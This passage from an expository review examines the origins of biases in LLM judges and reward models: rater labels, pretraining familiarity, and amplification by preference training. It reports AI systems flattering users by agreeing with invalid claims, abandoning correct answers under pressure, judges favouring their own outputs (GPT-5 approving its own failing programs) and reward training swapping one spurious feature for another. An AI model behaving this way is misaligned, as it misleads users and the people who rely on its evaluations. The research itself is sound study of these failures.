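Raters probably didn't teach reward models this preference directly. According to Leng and colleagues, existing training datasets generally contain neither requests for confidence scores nor answers that include them. If raters never compared a confidence score of 9 with a score of 2, their labels can't have recorded a preference between them.

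Raters could still be an indirect cause. A reward model that learned from labels to penalize "I'm not sure" might treat a low confidence score as another way to express doubt. The preference could instead come from pretraining, since high numbers often accompany praise in reviews and ratings. The effect was weaker when Leng and colleagues removed the instruction explaining the scale, which suggests that it depends partly on the model reading the number as a statement of confidence, but this fits both explanations. To distinguish them, researchers could test whether the preference exists before preference training, and whether it disappears when the training labels no longer favor unhedged answers.

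Preference training can reverse the bias, whatever its origin. Leng and colleagues trained their reward models further on pairs that favored high scores on chosen answers and low scores on rejected ones. The models then gave higher rewards to rejected answers with low scores than to rejected answers with high scores.

### Raters and agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for example by accepting a false claim or praising weak work. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) made the classic case that human preferences contribute to it in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They sampled 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 compare the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user. They then used a regression like the one LMSYS applied to Arena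 votes to estimate how strongly each feature predicted the human label. The regression predicted 71.3% of new labels correctly, almost as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which answer won. Truthfulness also helped an answer win. But no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, so if two answers differed only in how much they agreed with the user, the more agreeable one would win at most about 56% of the time.

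Authoritativeness was sometimes an even stronger predictor than agreement. Sharma and colleagues measured it by asking GPT-4 which answer was written in a more confident, commanding or forceful way. A plain statement can fit that description without any phrase like "I'm 100% certain", so this result doesn't necessarily conflict with the finding that raters don't favor emphatic certainty.

A more serious problem is that matching the user's preferences is often simply helpful. If a vegetarian asks for a dinner recipe, a rater who chooses a meatless one isn't rewarding flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tried to separate deserved agreement from sycophancy. They had a language model assess whether the user's claims were valid and how far each answer supported them, on a scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table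 shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more validating, minus the percentage in which it was less validating.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

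The overall preference for validation was weak, and the two answers often tied. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite similar results from Cheng and colleagues, who found slightly more social sycophancy in preferred answers across four datasets. They conclude that the preference is often strongest where agreement is appropriate, which weakens the claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter.

That conclusion fits HH-RLHF and Community Alignment better than Chatbot Arena. Arena voters preferred validation most strongly when the user's claim was invalid (bottom row). This may be because they were judging replies to their own questions, while HH-RLHF raters acted as users and Community Alignment recruited people to compare answers reflecting different values. A judge trained on Arena votes could therefore learn a real preference for replies that agree with invalid claims.

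These are raw comparisons, so some of the differences may come from length, tone or the strength of the competing models. If most users in a dataset make valid claims, raters will often be right to prefer the answer that agrees, but a reward model may still learn that agreement is good in general. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a model on the labels to test it.

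Raters may also choose a sycophantic answer because it convinces them. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and showed crowdworkers pairs of answers, one supporting the misconception and one explaining why it was wrong. The crowdworkers were judging replies to someone else's mistaken belief, so they had little reason to enjoy the agreement. Working without internet access, they usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize. Their sycophantic choices reflect a failure to spot falsehoods, as do the missed errors in assertive answers.

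The reward model used to train Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic chat model, made similar choices. It preferred the sycophantic answer to a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections gave no explanation, so the preference probably reflected detail as much as agreement. Against corrections that explained the error, the sycophantic answer usually lost, but it still won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The test was demanding because the researchers had generated 4,096 versions of each sycophantic answer and used another reward model to pick the best.

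### Agreement before preference training

Perez and colleagues (2022) had already found a reason to doubt that raters are the original source of sycophancy. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, users described themselves and their views, then asked a question about politics, philosophy or language research. According to the summary in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), large pretrained models tended to agree with the user before RLHF, which neither increased nor removed the tendency.

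This limits what the HH-RLHF regression can explain. Labels that favor agreement may preserve or strengthen sycophancy, but they can't have created a tendency that existed before training on them began. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning. They argued that a reward model that strongly penalized sycophancy should have removed it, so the labels may matter mainly because they failed to discourage it.

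*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) repeated the opinion test on three open models, with checkpoints from each training stage. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the user. Each question had two options, so guessing would give about 50%.

| Model | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
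| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |

Tülu 3, OLMo 3 and SmolLM3 all agreed with users well before preference training, and instruction tuning made each model more likely to do so. Preference training added about seven points for Tülu 3, two for OLMo 3 and nothing for SmolLM3. OLMo 3's largest increase came later, during reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Yang and colleagues also tested whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure and whether they flattered users who asked for advice. Across the three tests and three models, preference training increased sycophancy in four of nine cases, by an average of 4.2 points.

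Earlier studies disagreed about whether pretrained models are sycophantic. Yao and colleagues cite a 2023 replication by the blogger nostalgebraist, who found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's base models. Experiments by Yao and colleagues suggest that part of the disagreement comes from treating two behaviors as one. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model lines on multiple-choice questions, sometimes adding a claim such as "I think the answer is B". The claim influenced every pretrained-only model, and did so more strongly when it came from a professor than from an unreliable source.

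The researchers also let models answer first and then objected without giving a reason or another answer. Pretrained-only models largely kept their answers. Every later checkpoint gave up its answers more often than its base model did, including checkpoints that had gone through instruction tuning but not preference training. Deference to a claim in the prompt therefore seems to come from pretraining, and giving in during a conversation from later training, and both can appear without preference labels.

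These experiments measure how models answer users, not how they grade answers. A chat model that gives in to an objection might still mark down another model for doing so. Sharma and colleagues' test of the Claude 2 reward model is more direct evidence about judges. But that model learned from both human and machine labels, so the test can't show which of them led it to favor agreement.

A prompted judge can also get a bias toward agreement from its instructions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading criteria for 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the criteria rewarded agreement anyway. The criteria for social harmony favored answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

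Bhattacharjee and colleagues then trained copies of a small Llama model on the judge's scores. Copies trained with these criteria agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for copies trained with criteria that emphasized the opposite values. The rate was higher for all 20 values tested, but the researchers had selected values likely to produce this difference, and 20 random values gave mixed results. No human rater chose between answers during this training. The judge rewarded agreement because its written criteria called for it.

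## Pretraining text as the source: judges that favor probable wording

According to the pretraining explanation, a judge gives extra credit to wording it assigns a high probability because it was first trained to predict text.

### How probability could affect a verdict

Two correct answers can differ greatly in probability. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia, and a model assigns these made-up probabilities to the tokens of two possible answers, counting the period as a token:

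| Answer | Token probabilities | Total log probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital is Canberra. | 0.5, 0.8, 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 | −2.06 | 1.5 |
| Canberra holds that status. | 0.1, 0.02, 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 | −10.35 | 7.9 |

The user learns the same thing from either answer, but the second has more than five times the perplexity of the first. A judge that treats probable wording as a sign of quality would score the first higher.

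Grading doesn't require a preference for probable wording, since neither a prompted judge nor a reward model outputs the probability of the answer. But the underlying network was trained to predict text, and its internal state may well reflect how expected the answer was. Improbable wording also often signals a real problem, such as a typo or a false statement. A judge could learn that association from pretraining and then mark down answers that are merely unusual.

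### Judges that overrate probable text

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, called this tendency likelihood bias and measured it against human scores. They computed two numbers for each text:

likelihood score = log P(text | input, task description)

unfairness score = judge's score − human score

They first rescaled the judge's scores and the human scores to have the same mean and range. They then measured bias as the rank correlation between a text's probability and the judge's score minus the human score. The correlation is positive if the judge tends to overrate probable texts and underrate improbable ones.

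GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B both favored probable wording on two judging tasks. For sentences written from structured data, the correlations measuring this bias were 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.17 for Llama 2. For corrections of ungrammatical sentences, they were 0.43 and 0.21. On the first task, the bias was strongest for relevance (0.43 and 0.28), which has little to do with how probable a sentence is. It was weaker for GPT-3.5 on fluency (0.26), where probable wording deserves some credit.

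OpenAI did not provide the probabilities that GPT-3.5 assigned to the texts, so Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2's instead. GPT-3.5 still showed a larger bias than Llama 2. Either the two models find similar texts probable, or GPT-3.5 was responding to a feature that probable texts tend to have, such as short or simple sentences.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024), Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri asked whether familiarity could explain self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from others. They had eight chat models judge pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and compared the verdicts with the human votes. GPT-4's verdicts matched the votes 94.5% of the time when voters preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% when they preferred another model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among the eight judges, three of which slightly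 underrated their own answers.

Wataoka and colleagues then grouped the pairs by the difference in perplexity between the two answers. Four of the six judges favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than voters did, and whether the judge had written one of the answers made little difference for these four. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, which the researchers added later, also favored low perplexity more than voters did. All the judges assigned lower perplexity on average to their own answers than to other models' answers. The researchers concluded that self-preference may simply be a preference for familiar text.

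The evidence for that conclusion has gaps. The perplexity test left out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest self-preference, because its perplexities were unavailable. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items, and GPT-4 began its answer by saying it couldn't see the user's surroundings. Voters preferred GPT-3.5's plain list, but GPT-4 preferred its own answer. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may reward answers that follow its own policies, which it would have learned mostly after pretraining.

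A judge from the OpenAssistant project is also hard to fit into the theory. It favored low-perplexity text more than voters did, and its own answers had lower perplexity for it than other answers did, yet it slightly underrated its own answers. Something besides familiarity must have affected its verdicts. These tests also compare answers that differ in many ways, and the researchers did not change an answer's perplexity while keeping its content the same.

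### Familiarity or self-recognition

A judge might instead favor its own text because it recognizes the text as its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) gave pairs of news summaries to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 and asked each model which summary was better and, separately, which one it had written. GPT-4 distinguished its own summaries from those by the other two models and by people with 73.5% accuracy. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 were more than 90% accurate. The better a model recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

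Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line, with self-preference rising in step with self-recognition. This is evidence of a close link, but it doesn't show which causes the other, or whether a third factor causes both. The researchers say their experiments cannot fully establish causation, and they did not control for the quality of the summaries.

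Self-recognition may itself depend on familiarity. Panickssery and colleagues use "self-recognition" only for a model's ability to pick out its own text, without implying that it has any sense of self. A model could do this by choosing whichever text it finds more probable, in which case familiarity would cause both the recognition and its preference for that text.

If familiarity explains why a judge favors its own text, the judge should favor low-perplexity text by any author, and a label naming the author should make no difference. If recognition is the cause, the judge should favor whatever it takes to be its own work. The results from Chatbot Arena fit the familiarity account, since judges favored low-perplexity answers that they hadn't written. But when Panickssery and colleagues swapped the labels on the summaries, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 preferred the summary labeled as their own on one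 of the two datasets. They found no clear effect on the other dataset or for Llama 2.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed differences in writing style by having models select sentences that none of them had written. They gave ten models a list of 200 sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style, and had each model choose 20 that would make a good story. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7. The selections still differed by model, and a simple classifier could identify which of the ten had made a selection 50.7% of the time.

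Seven of the ten judges scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Most of this difference seemed to reflect quality, because nearly every judge scored certain models' selections highly. Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The remaining self-preference averaged 0.003 points, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06. The judges differed considerably, so this average may still hide biases for and against their own selections.

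We would expect this if self-preference came from familiar wording. But it also fits the recognition account, because a judge may not recognize its own choices in sentences that someone else wrote.

Chae and colleagues then told the judges who had made each selection, sometimes falsely. Selections labeled "your own selection" averaged about 4.9 points, and those labeled as another model's averaged about 4.5. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, and the true source of a selection made almost no difference. Familiar wording can't explain this, since only the label changed. A belief about authorship can therefore bias a judge, but developers don't normally tell a judge which answers are its own. For recognition to matter in ordinary grading, the judge would have to identify its own answers from the text.

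### Controlling for answer quality

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) controls for this by subtracting a reference judgment of each answer's quality from the judge's score. For questions the judge itself got wrong, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares how readily the judge picks its own wrong answer with how readily it picks one from a similarly capable model. This comparison is useful because a judge that can't solve a problem may also miss the errors in a solution, whoever wrote it. According to Chae and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty.

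Some self-preference remains even when software can check the answers. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had 12 models judge whether programs would pass specific tests. GPT-5 wrongly approved 38% of its own failures but about 2% of those by unrelated models. Part of that gap arises because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But when the researchers compared GPT-5 with each of three other strong models on tests that both had failed, GPT-5 was still 5 to 12 times as likely to approve its own failures as the other model's.

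Familiar wording is only one possible reason for self-preference. A judge that misinterpreted a programming problem when writing a solution may misinterpret it again when checking that solution. This would produce self-preference even if style and authorship had no effect on the judgment.

Pombal and colleagues also broke down self-preference by the length of the judge's outputs, by the perplexity of the text and by whether the judge recognized its own work. The table shows how many times as likely judges were to approve their own failures as those of unrelated models, so 1 means no self-preference. IFEval tests whether answers follow simple instructions, such as using no commas, and HealthBench tests medical advice. The length and perplexity columns compare the lowest and highest quarters.

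| Benchmark | Shortest / longest outputs | Lowest / highest perplexity | Recognized / not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 1.07 / 1.02 | 0.94 / 1.51 | 1.16 / 1.09 |
| HealthBench | 0.96 / 1.10 | 1.03 / 0.17 | 1.01 / 0.78 |
| LiveCodeBench (programs) | 0.90 / 5.32 | 1.48 / 0.00 | 1.88 / 0.72 |

For programs, self-preference appeared only when judges recognized their own work, which supports the recognition account. Long outputs had an even larger effect. The HealthBench results for perplexity fit the familiarity account, but many of the perplexity estimates are too uncertain to support a conclusion. For IFEval, for example, the estimate is 1.51, with a 95% interval from 0 to 5.49. Pombal and colleagues also analyzed each property separately, so the long programs and the recognized ones may largely be the same.

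Self-preference also varies more between judges than familiarity alone would predict. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared judges' ratings of their own answers with other judges' ratings of the same answers. GLM-4-Flash overrated its answers by 90%, while GPT-4o underrated its own by 38%. If models generally find their own text familiar, familiarity should push every judge toward its own answers, so something else must have outweighed it in GPT-4o.

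### The same judges before and after preference training

None of these tests shows when a judge acquires a preference for probable text. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for the answer in checkpoints of two model families, OLMo 2 and Zephyr, which is built on a Mistral base model. Each checkpoint judged 200 pairs of short stories by models from the other family. To include pretrained-only models, which can't follow grading instructions reliably, the researchers had every checkpoint complete a sentence about which story was better and read off the probabilities of "A" and "B". They then fitted this formula:

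P(judge picks x over y) = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

Surprise is the logarithm of perplexity, so a negative b means that the judge favors the more predictable story when length is held fixed.

| Judge | Pretrained only | Instruction-tuned | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | −0.057 | −0.048 | −0.064 | −0.069 |
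| Zephyr | +0.024 | +0.023 | +0.076 | same as previous |

The OLMo 2 results roughly fit the pretraining explanation. The base model already favored predictable stories, and later training hardly changed that. But this preference shifts the probability of a verdict by only about 2.3 percentage points for an average pair of stories. Its value is also the only one in the table that clearly differs from zero, and the Zephyr judges had a slight preference, if any, for less predictable stories.

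The stories in each pair came from different training stages, so the more predictable story usually also came from a more fully trained model. When Nik Khah and Bahreini controlled for this, the OLMo 2 base model's lean shrank to −0.032. With only ten story prompts, they could not rule out that later training roughly doubled the original lean.

They also tried to create pairs of stories that differed only in predictability. Raising the randomness of a Zephyr model's word choices made its stories less predictable but also less coherent. In one story, a map shows a river that "hasn't existed for centuries", and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map. The researchers compared eight pairs, including some that differed by chance, without knowing which story was more predictable, and preferred the more predictable one in six. A judge with the same preference would often be right,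 and some of the preference for low-perplexity text in other studies may be justified too, although that doesn't explain why judges favor such text more than people do.

The judges also did not always favor probable text, and their preference could depend on the question. Nik Khah and Bahreini gave them stories alongside copies with the words in random order. Zephyr's instruction-tuned judge chose the intact story 88% of the time when asked which was better, but chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time when asked which was more creative.

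### When people favor typical text too

People may share the preference for probable wording. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to judge easily read text as more truthful. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference typicality bias and add it to the standard model of human reward:

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α log π_ref(y | x) + ε(x)

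Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, and r_true is the answer's real usefulness. The term π_ref(y | x) is the probability that a model with only pretraining gives that answer, and ε is noise. The weight α measures how much raters reward typical text. If α is zero, raters care only about usefulness.

To estimate α, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt that had equal correctness ratings and tested whether the more probable answer was rated more helpful. α was 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. The predicted chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points higher for an answer one standard deviation more typical than average than for one equally far below average.

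The two answers about Canberra have average log probabilities per token of −0.41 and −2.07. With α at 0.57, the more familiar answer gets an advantage of about 0.95 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, raters would choose it about 72% of the time, although both answers are correct.

The researchers also checked four other preference datasets against five models. The chosen answer was more probable than the rejected one in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. Not all of these figures reflect purely human preferences, because GPT-4 labeled one dataset and another mixes human and machine labels.

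The HelpSteer estimate is more convincing, but equally correct responses can still differ in quality. A clear explanation may be both more probable and more helpful than a confusing one. Some of the estimated weight could therefore reflect clarity or completeness, which judges should reward.

If people do favor typical text, chat models trained on their preferences should learn to write it. Zhang, Yu and colleagues show that this training raises each answer's original probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β, where α is the strength of the preference for typical text and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Suppose two equally good jokes have original probabilities of 2% and 1%. If γ is 3, the first becomes eight times as likely as the second, up from twice as likely. This result predicts how models write, and their judging may not change in the same way.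 Nik Khah and Bahreini found that Zephyr's stories became more predictable from the base model to the final one, with surprisal per token, as measured by another model, falling by 24%. Zephyr's judging showed no shift toward predictable stories.

The origin of a judge's bias is hard to identify because human taste and pretraining statistics can predict the same verdict. For example, we can't tell from a judge's perplexity scores whether it learned to favor a stock phrase from raters who like familiar wording or kept the habit from pretraining.

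In Wataoka and colleagues' study, most judges favored familiar text more than the human voters did, so copying people like those voters wouldn't fully explain the bias. But preference training could have amplified a mild human bias toward such text. Christian and colleagues used a better test, in which they kept the human labels fixed and changed the base model.

### Probability and length

A preference for familiar text doesn't obviously explain why many judges favor long answers, because a longer text can be more or less familiar depending on the measure. Adding a token can never raise a text's total probability, but it can lower the text's perplexity, which is based on the average log probability per token. Suppose a model adds "I hope this helps!" to "The capital is Canberra." and each of the five new tokens has a probability of 0.8. The total log probability falls from −2.06 to −3.17,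 but the perplexity also falls, from 1.5 to 1.4, which means the longer answer is more familiar per token.

Studies of probable text therefore depend on which measure they use and whether they also control for length.

| Study | Measure | Control for length |
|---|---|---|
| Ohi and colleagues | Total log probability | No |
| Wataoka and colleagues | Perplexity | No separate control |
| Zhang, Yu and colleagues | Total in the formula, average per token in the estimates | No separate control |
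| Pombal and colleagues | Perplexity | Analyzed separately |
| Nik Khah and Bahreini | Average surprise per token | Yes |

In Ohi and colleagues' data, shorter texts tend to have higher likelihood scores, so part of the bias they measured could be a tendency to overrate short texts, the opposite of the usual length bias. In Wataoka and colleagues' data, a judge that favors long answers may appear to favor low perplexity, because long answers often contain predictable phrases.

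Averaging doesn't completely solve the problem either. The first few words of a text are hard to predict, and in a short text they make up more of the average. Nik Khah and Bahreini found that a one-word story, "Silence", had a surprise of 6.2 per token when scored without its prompt, compared with about 2 for typical base-model stories scored with their prompts. They therefore included the prompt in every calculation, as Wataoka and colleagues had done.

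Length still affected which story their judges chose as better after the formula adjusted for predictability. The Zephyr base model favored longer stories, while OLMo 2 favored shorter ones. Both preferences more than doubled by the end of training, from 0.071 to 0.175 for Zephyr and from −0.069 to −0.158 for OLMo 2. Given the adjustment, a preference for predictable text can't account for these changes.

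## Preference training as the source: how weak patterns in labels become strong preferences

Even when the labels lean only slightly one way, preference training can make a preference grow as the OLMo 2 and Zephyr judges' length preferences did. The growth comes partly from arithmetic and partly from how a model behaves when it can't recognize quality.

### From 55% to 100%

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers. One answer in each pair has a list, nothing else differs, and the raters pick the list 55% of the time. A reward model can fit these labels with a single number, w, which is the extra score it gives to a list. Under the Bradley-Terry formula the list wins with probability sigmoid(w), so the average training penalty is

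L(w) = −0.55 ln(sigmoid(w)) − 0.45 ln(1 − sigmoid(w))

The slope of this penalty is sigmoid(w) − 0.55. It reaches zero when sigmoid(w) = 0.55, which gives

w = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

The model's scores correspond to a 55% chance that the list version wins, the same rate as in the labels. But a judge usually has to pick a winner, and it picks the answer with the higher score. The list version always scores 0.20 higher, so the judge picks it in 100% of these pairs.

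Studies often compare such a judge with the majority vote of three raters, which exaggerates a weak preference much less. If each rater independently picks the list 55% of the time, at least two of the three will pick it about 57% of the time (0.55³ + 3 × 0.55² × 0.45).

| How often one rater picks the feature | Fitted weight | Majority of three raters | Judge that picks the higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
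| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 100% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 57% | 100% |
| 65% | 0.62 | 72% | 100% |
| 75% | 1.10 | 84% | 100% |

Larger panels behave more like the judge. A majority of 101 raters would pick the list about 84% of the time. A reward model's choice on each pair is in effect a majority vote of everyone who labeled the data.

Some of the "amplification" that researchers measure therefore comes only from turning a small difference in scores into a verdict. A judge with a skew rate of 100% may have learned exactly that raters prefer lists 55% of the time, so a high skew rate doesn't mean that training distorted what the raters wanted. The skew still matters in practice, because a leaderboard that counts wins will reward lists every time.

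The calculation depends on two assumptions. First, it treats every pair as a 55% choice. If all the raters wanted a list for 55% of the questions and none wanted one for the rest, a reward model that could tell the questions apart would also pick the list 55% of the time. Second, it assumes that nothing else differs between the two answers, but real rewrites always change a little more than intended. If these extra changes shift the score difference randomly, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the list wins about 84% of the time. With a standard deviation of 1, it wins only 58%. The same learned weight can therefore produce very different skew rates, depending on how cleanly the pairs isolate the feature.

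A better test for real amplification is to convert the score difference back into a probability and compare it with the labels. By this test, the OpenAssistant reward model that penalized hedging seems to have amplified the preference in its labels. Its scores implied a much stronger preference for plain texts than the labels showed, so picking the higher score can't explain the gap.

A prompted judge that assigns 55% probability to "A" also picks A every time if it always outputs the likelier letter. If it instead samples its verdict from those probabilities, it picks A 55% of the time.

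### Biases from labels that reward only quality

A judge can also learn a bias from raters who don't have it. Suppose raters ignore length and always choose the better answer, but the better answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. A model that can't recognize quality will learn a 70% preference for the longer answer, which corresponds to a weight of ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

A model that can partly recognize quality can still learn to prefer longer answers. Suppose it can tell which answer is better 80% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length. The best fit gives its quality estimate a weight of ln(0.8 / 0.2), or 1.39, and still gives length a weight of 0.85, because length helps to predict when that estimate is wrong. Raising the model's accuracy to 95% increases the first weight to 2.94 but leaves the second unchanged. Length becomes useless only when the model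 never makes a mistake about quality. When this model judges a counterfactual pair, in which both versions are equally good, it can only use length to choose between them, so it picks the longer version every time.

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, describe both routes formally for direct preference optimization. They divide an answer's features into core ones, which determine which answer people prefer, and spurious ones, which don't. A model can learn to rely on a spurious feature if chosen answers have more of it on average. It can also learn this if differences in the spurious feature correlate with differences in core features, which Moya and colleagues call leakage. The two often occur together, as in the example above, where chosen answers are longer on average only because better answers are longer.

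Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help, because both conditions are properties of the distribution the pairs come from. *Reward Bias Substitution* similarly notes that many different reward functions can explain the same preference data, however large the dataset, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one.

Spurious features also correlate with one another, and training can replace one with another. In an experiment from the same paper, researchers trained a small Llama model against a reward model with a penalty for length. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels. The experiment tested a chat model, not a judge, but it shows that removing one spurious feature from a reward can leave others for training to exploit.

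This route makes it harder to choose between the rater and preference-training explanations. The bias appears because the labels contain too few comparisons in which the longer response is the worse one.

### People and judges on the same rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues made the most direct comparison of people and judges. They tested five features: length, structure (mainly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. GPT-4o answered 100 questions for each feature and turned the answers into counterfactual pairs using Reber and colleagues' method of rewriting twice. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing.

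Three people judged each pair. Participants recruited online judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the researchers, who knew what the study was about, judged the vagueness pairs because those questions required expertise.

The judges were four reward models, built on Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models of different sizes, and three prompted judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four reward models were trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. The prompted judges were told only to pick the better response or declare a tie, and were given no grading criteria.

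The table shows how often people and the reward models picked the version with more of each feature. It leaves out pairs without a clear human majority, so each row is based on 85 to 98 pairs.

| Feature | People | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 89.5% |
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Sycophancy | about 50% | slightly lower than people |
| Vagueness | much lower than the reward models | about 61% |

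On average, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. The rate was over 50% for jargon and vagueness, about 41% for sycophancy and only about 13% for structure. Retraining on altered data reduced the average to 32.5%.

These conflict rates make the judges look worse than they are, because the raters often disagreed with each other. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting each unanimous pair as 1 and each two-to-one pair as 2/3. Raters who flipped coins would score 75% on this measure. The real raters scored 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Votes for a tie pull these figures down somewhat, but the human verdict on many pairs was clearly close to chance, so no judge could match it reliably. The overall rates in the table are more informative, since random disagreement partly averages out.

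Those rates don't fit a simple account in which training amplifies human preferences, because amplification can strengthen a preference but can't reverse it. The majority of raters preferred the longer version in only 33.7% of the length pairs. If the raters were independent, that would correspond to each one picking the longer version about 39% of the time. A reward model fitted to such choices would learn a negative weight for length, about −0.45, and would almost always pick the shorter version. The Skywork models tended to prefer the longer one.

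Jargon is different because its skew rate of 47.5% is close to the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. The reward models conflicted with people because people strongly preferred answers without jargon and the models did not. That preference may be reasonable, since GPT-4o had instructions to write the jargon versions for "a technically proficient audience", while the participants were ordinary online workers. An answer they couldn't follow was worse for them. So the jargon pairs probably differ in quality, and the reward models failed to penalize a real fault.

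The vagueness result may partly reflect structure. In the paper's printed example, the specific answer is in ordinary prose, while the vague one is a series of short points under headings such as "Data Utilization". A judge biased toward structure would prefer the vague answer even if it had no bias toward vagueness.

People and reward models agree almost completely on structure. This supports the rater explanation and leaves little for amplification to explain. It also shows that a model's very high skew rate may be no higher than the human rate.

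The excess is clearer in the prompted judges, which picked the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. They also differed from people on length and vagueness. Much of the sycophancy gap could come from judges amplifying a slight human preference for flattery. People may have such a preference even though their measured rate was about 50%, because with only 85 pairs the margin of error is roughly 11 points. The HH-RLHF labels that Sharma and colleagues studied favored agreement at most about 56% of the time, and a judge that always picked the likelier winner could turn a tilt of that size into a skew rate of 80%. But nobody outside the three companies knows which labels these judges were trained on.

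Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how strongly each feature correlated with verdicts on the rewritten pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but the change of sign is more important than the ratio. These correlations have the same problem as skew rates. A rater who picks the list 55% of the time produces a correlation of about 0.10, and a judge that has learned this preference perfectly produces a correlation of 1. A ratio of three could therefore arise without any distortion, but a change from negative to positive could not.

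### What the training labels favored

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 pairs of answers from the Skywork data to find out where the reward models' preferences came from. When only one answer was structured, it was labeled the better answer 65.5% of the time. When only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%. They conclude that standard training magnifies subtle patterns in the data into misaligned preferences.

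The structure result fits that account. A win rate of 65.5% corresponds to a weight of about 0.64, which should produce a high skew rate, and the reward models had one. But the participants' skew rate was just as high. Structured and unstructured answers in the training data also differ in many other ways, which would lower the win rate even if the preference for structure were strong. The same preference could therefore produce a 65.5% win rate in the training data and a 90% rate on pairs that isolate structure.

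This account explains jargon less well. If the labels favor jargon 54.4% of the time and nothing else matters, a judge should almost always pick the version with jargon. The reward models picked it less than half the time. Either the pattern in the labels was mostly due to something else, such as the better answers to technical questions being more technical, or it was chance. If only 300 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, a gap of 4.4 points would be within the margin of error.

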